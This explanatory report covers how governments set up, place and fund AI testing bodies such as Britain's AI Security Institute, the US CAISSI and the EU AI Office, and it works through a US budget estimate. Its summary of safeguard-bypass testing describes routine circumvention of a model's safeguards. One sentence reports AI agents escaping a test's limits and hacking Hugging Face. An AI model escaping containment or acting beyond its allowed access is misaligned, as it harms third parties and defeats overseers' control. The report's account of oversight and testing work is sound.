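# How governments build and fund their own capacity to study advanced AI and its risks

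## What these bodies are and why governments set them up

A technical oversight body is a government organisation whose own technical staff test and study advanced AI and report on it, whether or not it can enforce rules. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI). The United States has a small centre inside the Commerce Department, now called CAISSI, which has had three names in three years. The European Union has its AI Office, which also enforces EU law on AI. Japan, Singapore, Canada and France have similar bodies. Nearly all of them date from 2023 or later. They differ in size and powers, but each gives a government staff who can run tests themselves instead of reading a company's account of its own.

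### The information gap

The companies that build the strongest models know far more about them than any ministry does. When Britain founded its institute, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) reported that only a few private organisations were testing the most advanced systems, that developers did most of this testing in-house, and that nobody outside could verify the results. The developers had no common standard of quality, and they learned little from each other because competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what rival firms can share.

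Officials still have to decide whether a new model makes cyberattacks easy enough to change the advice to hospitals, how far Chinese models lag and what that implies for export controls on chips, and whether a department may let its staff use a given chatbot. The American centre, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the country's measurement agency, works on all three kinds of question. Its duties, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include testing for capabilities that threaten national security and assessing foreign models and the state of international competition. NIST reports that the centre also has an agreement to support evaluation when the federal government buys AI.

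A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as the technology advances. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A government can test such a model without anyone's permission, as the American centre did in April 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But officials can't download it before the public can. They can test a closed model earlier if the developer agrees to pre-deployment access, which means letting an outside body test the model before its public release.

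An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Red-teaming is adversarial testing, in which testers look for weaknesses by trying to make a model or its safeguards fail.

Suppose the question is whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) described how AISI approached questions like this in its first year:

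1. The developer gives the testers access to the model on the company's own servers and agrees to keep no logs of the tests.
2. The testers have agreed not to enter classified information, so they choose a harmless virus as a stand-in for the dangerous one.
3. They check whether the model can design advanced experiments or give detailed advice for the harmless virus. If it can, argues Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, it can do the same for the dangerous one.
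4. They try to get round the safeguards. In a joint test of a version of Anthropic's Claude, the British and American institutes found that they could do so routinely.
5. They report what they found, often without publishing it. The pre-release test of Google's Gemini Ultra turned up no significant new risks, two people with knowledge of it told TIME.

That last result means less than it might seem to. Irving told TIME that the science of evaluation is too weak to rule out every risk, and according to the founding paper, the testers do not intend to designate any system "safe". A test can establish that a danger exists, but a test that finds none may have missed one. A minister who treats such a result as a safety certificate has misunderstood what the testers can offer.

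### The 2021 proposal

Before any of these institutes existed, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments measure and monitor AI themselves. Jess Whittlestone was at Cambridge and Jack Clark was at the AI developer Anthropic. They used "measurement" to mean gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and "monitoring" to mean doing so repeatedly to detect changes. They thought the existing practice of convening experts when a problem arose was too ad hoc and too slow.

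Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to look first at systems already in use, and they took two studies of face recognition as their model. In 2018 an academic project, Gender Shades, showed that commercial systems from five companies performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its product in response. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred systems and produced some 1,200 pages of technical analysis. Both studies were occasional audits, but they wanted continuous results, so that officials could see whether a system still met a standard after its maker had updated it.

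They also wanted governments to track where AI was heading. Governments could use published papers to see which fields attract attention, and scores on public benchmarks to see where there is progress. Computing power could serve as an early warning, because the capability of some systems, such as language models, rises with the computation used to train them. Knowing who is using a lot of it would give governments a fair idea of who will field a highly capable system next. Governments could also follow particular areas closely, such as medical diagnosis or software that attacks other software. If offensive uses were developing much faster than defensive ones, that would be a reason to fund defensive work.

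Whittlestone and Clark argued in 2021 that their proposal would be cheap, though they gave no cost figure. The field already produces most of the data, much of it free, and a government could start with small pilot projects, at minimum by funding teams in existing agencies that already do similar work. Officials would have no privileged access to company information and would see only what an ordinary customer could. That restriction did a lot to keep the proposal modest, and the later institutes dropped it. Testing unreleased models requires negotiating with developers, hiring people who could work for those developers instead, and running secure facilities, so the 2021 paper is not evidence that a body like AISI would be cheap.

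The argument for usefulness has held up better. They reasoned that if government does the work itself, the people measuring AI sit close to the people making policy and can answer their questions. The state also gains staff who understand the technology and can advise other departments, and it owns datasets and tools it can reuse for new purposes. They expected that the likely failure would be a measurement body with no connection to the right parts of government, producing information that nobody used to make decisions. Their remedy was to begin with projects that a specific official had asked for.

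They predicted that if governments did nothing, companwould release harmful systems that officials had no tools to address, surprises would lead to rushed and badly informed laws, and private interests would fund measurement to suit themselves. By the British government's own account, the predicted surprise came with ChatGPT. In her foreword to the founding paper, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called its release a "Sputnik moment" and admitted that its progress had been unexpected.

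Governments also had to decide whether to build a new institution or adapt an existing one. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, argued that a purpose-built institution might be quicker and cheaper than reforming an old one, but warned that new institutions are hard to change once established, so early choices constrain later ones. That warning has held up less well, since politicians rewrote the stated purpose of both the British and the American body within two years of founding them.

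### Foundings and renamings

Britain's AI safety institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced on 24 April 2023 in a press release titled *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Foundation models are large AI systems with many uses. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the country's COVID-19 vaccine taskforce and had it report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Most of the release concerns growth, national capability and the adoption of AI in public services. It presents safety mainly as a way to give businesses and the public the confidence to adopt AI.

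The emphasis shifted within months. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, asked the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for access to their models before release, and, according to TIME, each agreed. On 7 September ministers renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the UK Parliament's record. Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, and the government published its functions on 2 November, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The institute took over the taskforce's safety research and testing, while the work on adoption and national capability stayed in the science department. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI, and it had four priorities for testing: misuse, harm to society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control.

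The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups these three as technical government bodies with a clear safety mandate and no regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office, launched in early 2024, had a much broader remit. France put more weight on innovation from the start.

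On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team at the institute on criminal misuse and stated that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", but its stated priorities had, since those of 2023 included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was among the critics in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

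The cut was narrower than people had feared, though. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in the department were dealing with bias, and kept possible dangers from the models themselves within the institute's remit. By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute still listed research on how AI might influence people's views and how society can withstand AI's spread. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* describes the institute's current mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

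The United States went further in June 2025, when the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick said that censorship and regulation had been passed off as national security for too long, although the institute had no power to regulate. Testing continued, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also gave the center new purposes: to serve as industry's main point of contact in government, to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and to secure American dominance of international AI standards.

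The second renaming of the American centre, in autumn 2026, barely changed its stated purpose. In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and Reuters was using the new name by 12 October (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). The duties on the centre's official page are worded almost exactly as they were in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre still tests commercial AI, though a newcomer could easily think it studies only superintelligence in the usual sense, a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

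### Four different jobs

Much of the argument about these bodies comes from confusing four jobs. Testing and research establish what a model can do and how it fails. Setting standards means writing down how others should test or build. Regulating means being able to compel a company, for instance to hand over information or change a product. Promoting industry means helping companies sell their systems and everyone else adopt them.

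One agency can have several functions. In American road safety, a single agency crashes the cars, publishes the data and prescribes national standards, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The functions are divided less neatly in AI. AISI does testing and research, and its founding paper states that it is not a regulator and is not responsible for decisions to release a model. The EU's AI Office both evaluates models and regulates the market. Standards also vary in strength. Araujo and colleagues contrast the voluntary procedures that the American and Japanese institutes develop with the European ones, which feed into regulation.

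The American centre tests AI models, works on voluntary standards and promotes American AI. In slides from March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for it, beginning with the spread of AI through the American economy and including support for the adoption of American AI abroad. Because the centre also has the job of helping American models compete, readers have reason to check the method behind its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek as well as the score, though this role doesn't make the evaluation wrong.

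The distinction also determines what a body can be blamed for. If a company releases a model over AISI's objections, AISI has not failed at its job, because it has no power to stop a release. Whether someone in government should have that power is a question for ministers.

### Why not leave it to others?

Companies already test their own models, universities study them, and private firms sell evaluations, so there is a serious objection to paying for a government version. Araujo and colleagues record complaints that the institutes duplicate existing organisations, particularly standards bodies, and that closeness to industry may compromise their impartiality. Irving conceded that, with the access AISI then had, certain experiments could only be done inside a developer. Whittlestone and Clark themselves expected outsiders to do part of the work, with government setting the objectives and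 keeping the core data and tools.

The usual argument for having governments test AI models starts with their access to state secrets. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run tests touching on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. That is true of only some tests. AISI's testers kept classified material out of the models and used stand-ins, and the American centre's mandate covers only unclassified evaluations. Secret knowledge still helps testers choose a good stand-in and judge how much an answer would help an attacker, but it is not a reason for civil servants to run a general test of programming skill.

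Neutrality is the better argument for a public body. A developer that tests its own model has a commercial reason to release it whatever the result, and a private evaluator needs to win its next contract. A public body has neither motive, and rival companies may tell it things they could not lawfully or comfortably tell each other. But while access is voluntary, its testers need the companies' goodwill, and Irving admitted to TIME that this kind of relationship is hard to avoid.

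Whittlestone and Clark observed that projects at think tanks and companies can be short-lived, whereas a government-mandated function should last. Britain's institute has so far lasted through a change of governing party and a change of name. But by November 2026 the American centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Being part of the state did not secure its continuity, which depends on the terms of the mandate and who can change them.

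## Choosing the mandate and the place in government

A mandate sets out what a body must do and what it may do. The body's place in government matters nearly as much, because the parent department usually runs the hiring, holds the budget and provides the minister who answers for the results. Since 2023, governments have made these choices in roughly five ways, usually in a hurry.

### The models in use

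Britain created AISI inside a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with no agency between it and the technology secretary and no law establishing it. This arrangement was quick to set up, and the institute soon recruited some leading researchers. It couldn't punish companies, so they had little to fear from it. Araujo and colleagues suggest that being part of government also helped the first institutes get sensitive information from other agencies and access to models, since firms that refused access could expect tougher rules later.

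The weakness of creating a body by ministerial announcement is that it may not last, because a minister can rename or move it the same way. AISI has survived changes of governing party and name, but it lost its department in 2026.

That happened in July, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham merged the science department with the business department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). Seven weeks later, ministers admitted that they had still not found a place for parts of the old department, Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*.

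AISI now seems to be close to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. In September, the Cabinet Office published *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung, until then AISI's chief technology officer, also became security adviser to the prime minister's new AI Taskforce. Lord Vallance chairs the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), and it sits in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

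Other signs point to the merged department. In September, the chair of the Commons science committee addressed a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, at both departments. The Commons committee that scrutinises the merged department took evidence from AISI in October, according to its notice *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). None of these documents states that AISI has formally moved. Anyone dealing with AISI should probably treat the Cabinet Office as its political home and ask which department holds its budget.

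The American centre is lower in government, in NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Being in a measurement agency has advantages. NIST writes voluntary standards and doesn't issue fines, so companies can show the centre a model without giving evidence to an enforcement agency. The centre can also call on NIST's other laboratories. Hiring is harder. NIST has a special power to appoint critical technical experts, but the law caps it at 15 people. The centre also handles only unclassified evaluations and must rely on other agencies for classified ones. Its position is fragile because it exists by a commerce secretary's decision, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* points out. In October 2026 Reuters reported that officials from the centre were to move to the White House.

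The EU AI Office is a regulator with its own testers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the office by its own decision in January 2024. The EU's AI Act then gave the Commission powers over the makers of general-purpose models, and the office exercises those powers. The office can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require the maker to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine the maker up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

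One of the office's units works on AI safety, while others deal with compliance, innovation policy and research. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but that total includes lawyers, economists and policy officers, so it is a poor guide to how many people can test a model.

Of the five models, this one is the hardest to abolish, because a new Commission can't repeal a law alone. It was also the slowest to arrive. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, but under the Act's timetable its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only in August 2026. The office hires under EU staff rules, and companies are likely to send lawyers as well as engineers to meetings. The office is poorly placed to work with secret information, because intelligence services belong to the member states.

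Japan set up its institute as a coordinating hub within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The institute announced early on that it would do no research and development of its own. Araujo and colleagues describe an office that surveys evaluation methods, drafts guidance, gathers what industry and universities know, and plans to adopt tests developed by other countries' institutes. A hub like this needs few scarce specialists, starts quickly and threatens no company. But it depends on other people's work, and it has less to pass on now that the American centre no longer publishes its research. Because it does little testing, it also won't be the first to learn of a new danger, however much secret information its government would let it see.

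Some governments have gone further and formed their institutes as networks of existing institutions. In January 2025 the French government announced a national institute that joins four existing bodies, including the cybersecurity agency and the computing research institute Inria, without creating a new legal entity. India announced a "hub and spoke" institute the same month, in which universities and research institutes do the work. The members of these networks already have staff, equipment and sometimes security clearances, and they will still exist when the government changes.

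The danger with a network is that it adds nothing, so it is worth asking of any network whether its members would have done the same work without it. When Araujo and colleagues looked at China's AI Safety Network in 2024, it had little government involvement, and they could not tell whether its members would have done the listed projects anyway.

In the table below, the staff figures for Britain and the United States and the details for Japan and China come from Araujo and colleagues. They are two years old, so they show little beyond how large these efforts were at the start.

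| Body | Home | Legal basis | Powers over companies | Staff (date of figure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | Science department until July 2026; since then apparently close to the Cabinet Office | Ministerial decision | None; tests by agreement | Dozens of researchers (2024) |
| US centre | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Decision of the commerce secretary | None; voluntary standards and tests | About a dozen (2024) |
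| EU AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision, then the AI Act | Information, evaluation, restriction or withdrawal, fines | More than 125 in all functions (2025) |
| Japan's institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | None; guidance | No figure (2024) |
| France's institute | Four existing bodies | Government decision, no new legal entity | None of its own | Members' own staff (2025) |
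| India's institute | Hub, with universities and research institutes | Government decision | None | Members' own staff (2025) |
| China's network | Member institutions | No clear government basis | None | Members' own staff (2024) |

### What the first institutes had in common

Araujo and colleagues found that the British, American and Japanese institutes all had technical staff, a safety mandate and no regulatory powers. None was a large bureaucracy or a catch-all office for AI policy. All three worked on research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations at the centre, although by October 2024 only Britain had published much on concrete evaluations.

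They saw the narrow mandate as an advantage because AI policy as a whole is too big for one office. A body that doesn't allocate budgets, pay benefits or make political appointments also needs fewer procedures to keep it fair, so it can keep up with a fast-moving field.

This is plausible, but there was little evidence for it. The oldest of the three institutes was less than a year old, and the only regulator available for comparison, the EU's, had barely started.

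Araujo and colleagues also expected criticism of the narrow mandate from two sides. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute had argued that developers can game red-teaming and benchmarks, that such tests cover bias poorly, and that testing a model in isolation reveals little about its effects once people use it in a particular setting. Other critics, many of them American interest groups, complained that attention to safety would hold back innovation. Araujo and colleagues advised publishing an order of priorities with the reasons for it, so that people could see their concern was on the list even if it ranked low.

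The 2025 renamings were in line with what the critics who favored growth wanted. The study had also credited the institutes' lack of regulatory powers with keeping them out of political fights, but Lutnick still included the American institute in his complaints about regulation.

### Should the tester also regulate?

Companies talk more freely to people who can't fine them, which is the main argument for keeping testers and regulators apart. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would let the US centre publish what a company shared with it only if the company agreed. It would also bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using the information to regulate the activity it concerned.

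A rule that stops regulators from using what a company gives the centre would appeal to companies, but it could make enforcement harder. Suppose the centre learns from a developer's own documents that a safeguard against requests for help with bioweapons fails half the time. The director could warn the National Security Council, but a regulator who wanted to act would have to establish the failure from some other source.

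Procedure is another reason to separate research from regulation. A regulator has to give companies a hearing, keep records that will stand up in court and treat similar cases the same way. These requirements are proper, but they slow the work. A research team that has to follow them will publish less and lose people who came to do research.

British MPs have taken up the argument from accountability. On 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the government should decide what risk is acceptable and answer to Parliament for those decisions, with research institutions informing them. Testers can establish how much a model helps an attacker, but whether the public should accept that risk in return for the model's benefits is not a technical question.

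The committee wrote that AISI's work has depended on voluntary cooperation and access to talent, both of which the country should protect and strengthen. But it also listed ten gaps in Britain's framework, including no statutory powers for access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment. So the committee wants the state to have powers that AISI lacks, without damaging the cooperation AISI relies on. Its summary doesn't name who would hold the power to halt a release, which is the hardest part of the design.

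Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called in September for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Ministers have not committed themselves. In a reply to the business committee's chair the same month, Narayan (2026) promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as being on "a delicate path" as the calls for regulation grow.

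People who would combine the two jobs point first to the limits of voluntary cooperation. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the incident. The business committee warned that a company cooperating by choice can still keep a new model from the testers until launch, stay silent about an incident, or do nothing when a public body's assessment of its model contradicts its own.

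The strongest reason to put testing and regulation in one body is that testers may think a model is dangerous when the company doesn't. Somebody with authority then has to understand the test well enough to defend a decision in court, and knowledge gets lost if that person works elsewhere. Two bodies would also compete for the same few specialists. Access and incident reports are a weaker reason to combine the roles, because a law can give both to a separate tester. The United States already combines testing and regulation in road safety.

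The EU ought to be the test of all this, but its record is too short, because the office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models for about four months. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues thought the EU unlikely to do evaluation work at the frontier except in partnership with Britain and the United States, because of its limited money, talent and access to the top companies. If that still holds, any failure will show how a regulator does with weak testers, and the combination of strong testers and legal powers will remain untried. The cases to watch for are those where the office acts on its own evaluation, and those where companies show it a model earlier than the law requires.

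"Regulation" in this dispute covers several powers that a legislature could grant separately. The business committee treats access to models, incident reporting and the power to halt deployment as separate gaps. A legislature could give the tester a legal right to see models and receive incident reports, and give a minister or regulator the power to stop a release after consulting the tester. Companies would be warier of the tester than they are now, but it would still not be the body that punishes them. This looks like the better option for a country that can staff two bodies. A country with only ten suitable specialists should probably keep them together and accept that companies will be less candid with them.

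### Founding by decision or by statute

A minister can set up a testing body in months, but giving it the power to compel companies or anyone else requires a law. Research, advice and testing by agreement need only a decision and a budget.

Setting up an institute by executive decision is much faster than doing it by statute. Britain went from announcement to institute in about seven months. The EU took more than five years to get from a proposed law to working powers, and the United States has had a centre for three years without passing a statute for it. The best sequence to copy is the EU's, in which the Commission set up the office itself, started hiring, and let the legislators supply the powers afterwards.

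If Congress ordered the Commerce Department by statute to run a centre, a new commerce secretary could not quietly close it. But a law can require a centre to exist and still leave it without a director, money or useful work. A statute also fixes the wording of the mandate, while the technology changes every few months. Stix's warning about early choices applies with more force when only a legislature can undo them.

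### The American bills of 2026

Congress tried throughout 2026 to put the US centre into law, in several texts that differ considerably on what the centre would become.

The earliest was the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act, which Senator Todd Young introduced on 26 February. A summary on the bill-tracking site congress.wiki describes a centre at NIST that would develop voluntary testing standards, a consortium of outside organisations, and a seven-year programme of shared testbeds. The bill would also extend NIST's special hiring power to 2035. Nearly everything in it is voluntary for companies. The summary does not state how much funding the bill would authorise. As of May, the bill had not advanced.

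The Great American AI Act draft, dated 2 June, is far more ambitious. The commerce secretary would have 60 days to establish the centre and another three months to appoint a director. The draft lists 27 duties for the director, many of them familiar, such as evaluating American and foreign systems and writing voluntary guidelines. The director would also have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council, which would be a real gain for a small office inside a standards agency.

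One duty would make the centre partly a regulator. The director would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, and large developers would have to hire them, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The centre would set the auditors' qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, read their reports, discipline them, and refer suspected violations to the attorney general, whose department would bring any cases. This role is hard to reconcile with the ban on using company information to regulate, and the courts might have to decide which audit findings the ban covers.

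The draft authorises $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, but Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate appropriation. The centre could also charge fees to auditors and large developers. The whole section would expire three years after becoming law, so the centre would have a legal basis for less than one presidential term.

The House Science Committee took up a narrower bill, also Obernolte's, on 25 June. It would put the centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) records a unanimous vote in favour. Members reached agreement partly by postponing the decision on how much funding the centre needs. Obernolte called the sum insufficient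 for the centre's responsibilities and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on technical experts.

A fourth text followed on 23 July, when Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill grew out of the June draft, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). An under secretary would license auditors, according to a summary by the tracking service PolicyRisk. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and violations would carry civil penalties of up to $10 million. The bill would therefore give the power to stop a model to a politician rather than to the head of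 the testing centre, roughly the division that the British committee's reasoning favours.

None of the four has become law. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Dille (2026) notes in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats take over the majority in January. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

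Part of the trouble comes from the bills' other provisions. The June draft would override many state laws on AI. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called that a "non-starter", the Washington Examiner reported. The House Science bill left that issue out and passed its committee without a dissenting vote. That doesn't prove it would pass the House, but a government that wants a statute for its testing body should keep it short and separate from the larger dispute over who regulates AI.

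### Writing the mandate

The following order of work should avoid most of the mistakes above.

1. List the decisions that the body should inform in its first two years, with the official who will take each one. Drop any topic that no official claims.
2. Assign the jobs of testing, setting standards, regulating and promoting industry. Name the organisation that will do each job the new body won't.
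3. Take the powers one at a time: seeing models, receiving incident reports, publishing findings, halting a release. Write down who holds each and whether it needs a law.
4. Write the rule on company information, with an exception for serious danger to the public.
5. Put a headcount and a cost against every duty, then delete duties until the total fits the money that the legislature has actually voted.
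6. Only now choose the host. Look for a department that can hire outside normal pay scales, handle classified material and put up with unwelcome results.
7. Found the body by ministerial decision if speed matters. Follow with a short statute that covers its existence, its right to information and its duty to report to the legislature, and leave the choice of tests to the director.

The clearest sign of a bad mandate is a long list of duties with little money behind it. The June draft lists 27 duties, including helping the labor secretary identify occupations that should have priority for training and examining how the government might use AI against fraud. These may be worth doing, but not by the people responsible for finding out whether a new model can hack into a power station. Even the full $100 million would come to less than $4 million a duty. A director in that position will choose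 which duties to neglect without first telling the legislature.

The draft's loose wording is also a warning. Its section on the centre defines "foreign adversary", which the centre's list of duties never uses, but not "foreign competitor", which the list uses four times. A director could take "foreign competitor" to mean China alone or every country with an AI company, and the two readings would lead to quite different evaluation programmes.

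Other signs take longer to show. If staff can't say which minister they answer to, nobody will defend their budget. If the mandate doesn't require a specific official to read the findings, the body will end up publishing reports that officials don't read. If the mandate expires in three years, good researchers will start looking for other jobs after two.

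## Working out the budget and finding the money

Governments should set the budget for a technical oversight body by first estimating what its duties will cost. Instead, they often announce a round figure, such as the £100 million with which Britain started its taskforce, and the staff find out afterwards how much work it covers. Estimating the costs first takes a few days with a spreadsheet and gives the finance ministry assumptions it can challenge.

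### Costing the duties

Suppose the mandate requires the body to test new models for their usefulness in cyberattacks. Suppose also that eight models a year are worth testing, and that each test takes three people six weeks. The testing then takes 144 person-weeks a year. If one person works about 44 weeks a year, the body needs a little over three posts for this work, and more if the same people have to improve the tests between models.

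After deciding how many posts each duty needs, a government can multiply that number by the all-in cost of an employee, which covers benefits, space, equipment and administration as well as salary. It then adds the cost of staff who don't test anything, such as managers and recruiters, and of outside contracts and computing.

In May 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published a cost estimate for the US centre along these lines. It took the centre's duties from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and from Lutnick's announcement renaming the centre. IFP sorted the duties into four workstreams, spoke to people at leading evaluation organisations, compared its staffing figures with those of bodies such as AISI, and produced two budgets.

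The smaller budget, $26 million a year, would pay for a "limited" centre. Its staff would run core tests on new American and foreign models, checking for Chinese propaganda, hidden backdoors and the ability to help with weapons and cyberattacks. They would also write baseline standards and keep a small team in international standards bodies. The centre would have little influence over what the intelligence agencies collect on foreign AI projects.

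The larger budget, $84 million, would pay for an "equipped" centre that could carry out every duty on the list. It would test more models more often and work closely with the intelligence agencies. It would also help set up a clearing house through which banks, utilities and other operators could warn each other of AI-enabled attacks.

IFP estimated that each post would cost roughly $350,000. It multiplied a federal salary of $195,200 by 1.8, because NIST's internal operations cost 1.78 times its salary bill. IFP used the same figure for every post, and acknowledges that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

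| Workstream in the equipped centre | Cost a year | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring the field and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Distributing findings, shaping international standards, working with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 148 |

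The costs are IFP's. The posts come from dividing each cost by the unrounded figure of $351,360, and they land so close to whole numbers that IFP probably started from these headcounts. (Dividing the total by a round $350,000 gives 149.)

Nearly half the money goes to developing tests and standards. IFP expects most of the engineering to come early, and says the engineers can then run the tests, since a finished test can last for many years. That seems optimistic, because a test loses most of its value once every new model passes it. A finance ministry that expects to need fewer engineers later may instead have to pay for a new set of tests.

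### From $52 million to $84 million

IFP describes the remaining costs in words. It allows one support post for every six to ten technical ones. It adds 10% to the staff bill for other overheads. On the sum of those two, which it treats as the base, it adds 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. As a formula:

total = staff bill × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) = staff bill × 1.298

A total of $84 million therefore implies a staff bill of about $64.7 million. The four workstreams take $52 million of that, leaving $12.7 million for support staff, or 36 posts. That is one support post for every four others, well above the ratio IFP states. At the stated ratio, the other 148 posts would need 15 to 25 support staff, and the whole budget would be $74 million to $79 million.

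| Millions of dollars a year | Fitted to IFP's total | With 25 support staff | With computing at 30% of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four workstreams, 148 posts | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Support staff | 12.7 | 8.8 | 12.7 |
| Other overheads | 6.5 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Contracts and grants | 7.1 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Computing | 5.7 | 5.3 | 21.4 |
| Total | 84.0 | 78.9 | 99.7 |

IFP's written method doesn't account for the other $5 million to $10 million. IFP describes the total as "up to" $84 million and links to a public spreadsheet of the individual costs. The number of support staff is worth checking there before reusing the total.

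IFP's estimate may also count some overheads twice. The 1.8 multiplier already reflects NIST's operating costs, and IFP then adds another 10% for overheads. If the multiplier covers all overheads, the total falls by $7.6 million.

These errors are modest for an estimate of this kind, and the administration's own figures give a rough check on it. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a hearing briefing, sets out the 2027 budget request. The administration asked for $16.053 million more for the centre and for 34 new posts in AI work, which is about $472,000 per post with everything included. IFP's budget comes to $456,000 for each of its 184 posts. Some of the 34 posts may be elsewhere in NIST, so the match could be partly luck, but $84 million is at least a believable budget for 184 people. The same arithmetic gives the limited centre about 57 people.

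The computing budget is the assumption most likely to be wrong. IFP sets it at 8% of the base, which comes to $5.7 million a year for the equipped centre and less than $2 million for the limited one, and tests are becoming more expensive to run. At 30% of the base, computing would cost the equipped centre $21.4 million a year and raise its total budget to almost $100 million. If the legislature capped the budget at $84 million, the centre would have to shrink from 184 people to 155, losing 29 posts, as many as IFP gives to the entire fourth workstream.

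A share of the base is also easy to confuse with a share of the whole budget. If computing took 30% of the whole budget, the total would be $112 million. A budget paper should state which one it uses.

For quick estimates, dividing $84 million by the 148 workstream posts gives about $568,000 per post, including its share of support, contracts and computing. At that rate, the cyberattack tests in the example above would cost about $1.9 million a year. Salaries differ between countries, so other governments can reuse the percentages more safely than the dollar figures.

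### What Congress has provided

Congress gave the US centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, the same amount as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

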